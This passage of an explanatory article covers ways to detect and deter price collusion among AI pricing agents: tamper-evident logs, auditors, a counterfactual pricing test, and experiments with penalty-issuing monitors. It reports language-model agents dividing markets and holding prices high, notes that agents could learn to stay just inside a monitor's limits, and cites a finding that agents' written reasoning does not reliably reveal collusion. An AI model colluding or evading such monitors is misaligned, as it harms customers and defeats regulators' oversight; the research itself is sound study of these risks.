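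1 − (1 − z)^N.

If z is only 1%, this chance is 63% after 100 sales and over 99% after 500. Reducing the number of requests therefore achieves little in a busy market. Sellers would have to receive none, and so would their agents, subsidiaries and trade association.

This may make the log less accurate for honest users, because it loses the sellers' expertise. But Cong and He cite research suggesting that record-keepers who don't use the ledger could still make it reliable if there are enough of them. Buyers' agents could keep some of the records, since they know whether the goods arrived.

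A record-keeper could still sell what it learns to the sellers. Competition between logs might discourage this, because buyers could move to one that kept its records private. Cong and He see such competition as a possible check on collusion but warn that one blockchain may become dominant, because users gain from being on the same one as everyone else.

### Giving auditors and regulators the details

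A log could let buyers read delivery records while allowing only an auditor or a regulator to see prices, quantities and customer names. Cong and He suggest giving the regulator its own access to the ledger. The regulator would then receive the records promptly, and sellers could not alter them before an inspection. They point out that a government with the power to investigate could obtain much the same information in an ordinary market, so the gain is mainly in speed and reliability.

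Buyers would have to trust the auditor's answer instead of checking the details themselves. The auditor would also hold every seller's prices in one place, which makes a leak or a bribe valuable. Letting the sellers choose and pay the auditor would weaken the safeguard further, since the citric acid cartel used independent auditors to check on its own members.

An auditor also has to recognise collusion in the data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that needs the records of a single seller's pricing program but not its source code. The auditor calculates whether the seller could have earned more, given the market conditions at the time, by consistently replacing one price with another. A seller that keeps to a collusive price passes up such gains because it fears retaliation, so it should fail the test. The program has to vary its prices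 enough to show how customers respond, and Hartline and colleagues find that this costs a good program little.

Suppose a bakery sells 1,000 loaves at 3 euros, and its records show that it would have sold 1,500 at 2.80. If a loaf costs 2 euros to make, the bakery earned 1,000 euros and could have earned 1,200, so it fails the test. If it claims that a loaf costs 2.50, the figures become 500 and 450, and it passes. Any claimed cost above 2.40 would let it pass. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that a seller could pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. Where sellers have to report their costs, a regulator could require prices that fit the reported figures.

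Since the test works on one seller at a time, an auditor can check the sellers without their seeing each other's records. Each could keep a private tamper-evident log. Reading the agents' written reasoning is a less reliable shortcut. Lee and Park (2026) compared nine language models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that reading this reasoning is not enough on its own to detect collusion.

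### Fining sellers under published rules

An auditor can also act while the sellers are still trading. *Institutional AI* tested this with pairs of AI agents that chose how much of each of two goods to produce. Such agents can collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one good. The study scored every run from 0 to 4 (severe collusion) by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the levels expected from competing firms.

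It compared three arrangements, using six combinations of models and 90 runs for each arrangement. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also forbade collusion. In the third, an automatic monitor read the public market results and applied a published set of rules. A suspicious pattern led to a warning, then to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally to a suspension, usually of a few rounds. Agents could earn back their good standing. The system recorded each decision in a log that it could only add to.

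| Arrangement | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Instruction not to collude | 3.02 | 44% |
| Monitor with penalties | 1.82 | 6% |

The penalties lowered the average score in all six combinations. The instruction alone had mixed effects, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini divided the market more after receiving it. The penalties are meant to deter collusion by making the chance of detection multiplied by the expected penalty at least equal to the gain from colluding. If a bakery gains 3,000 euros a month and has a one in four chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 12,000 euros.

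These results probably overstate what customers would gain. The monitor looked for specialisation and concentration, the same signs the study used to measure collusion, so agents could have learned to avoid them while still producing too little. The firms' total profit fell by 16%, but some of that was fines, which don't lower what customers pay. Suspending one of two sellers, which happened 12 times, also leaves customers with a monopolist for a while. The study warns that firms could learn to stay just inside fixed limits.

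We can learn more about penalties than about logs from the experiment, because no version left out the log or hid one firm's results from the other. The agents could see past quantities, prices and market shares under every arrangement, and the log recorded the monitor's decisions.

### A simulated regulator for prices

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three measures on agents that set prices. Two agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 competed for 300 rounds in the standard two-seller market. Half of the runs used an instruction that warned against undermining profitability, and the other half used one that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The measures were:

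- A warning that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise persistently high prices.
- A penalty that the agents didn't know about, which grew with the likelihood of detection and the accumulated overcharge. They saw only their profit after the deduction.
- A third seller that chose its price at random, close to the competitive price for two sellers.

The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds.

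| Measure | Price with the profitability instruction | Price with the lower-price instruction | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.39 |

With the profitability instruction, the warning removed just over half of the overcharge and the hidden penalty removed most of it. The third seller pushed prices below the competitive level for that market, which Garra notes may be more pressure than a regulator would want. Adding a seller is also a much bigger intervention, because the new competitor takes customers.

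Garra calls the results exploratory. Each figure comes from seven runs with one model, and he set the strength of the penalty by judgement. Under his settings, two sellers that held the monopoly price would lose almost half their profit. In the last 50 rounds, sellers with the profitability instruction lost about 5% on average.

The simulated regulator, unlike a real one, also knew the exact competitive price and could measure every overcharge against it. A regulator reading a bakery's log would first have to estimate that price from the bakery's costs, which the bakery would have an incentive to exaggerate.
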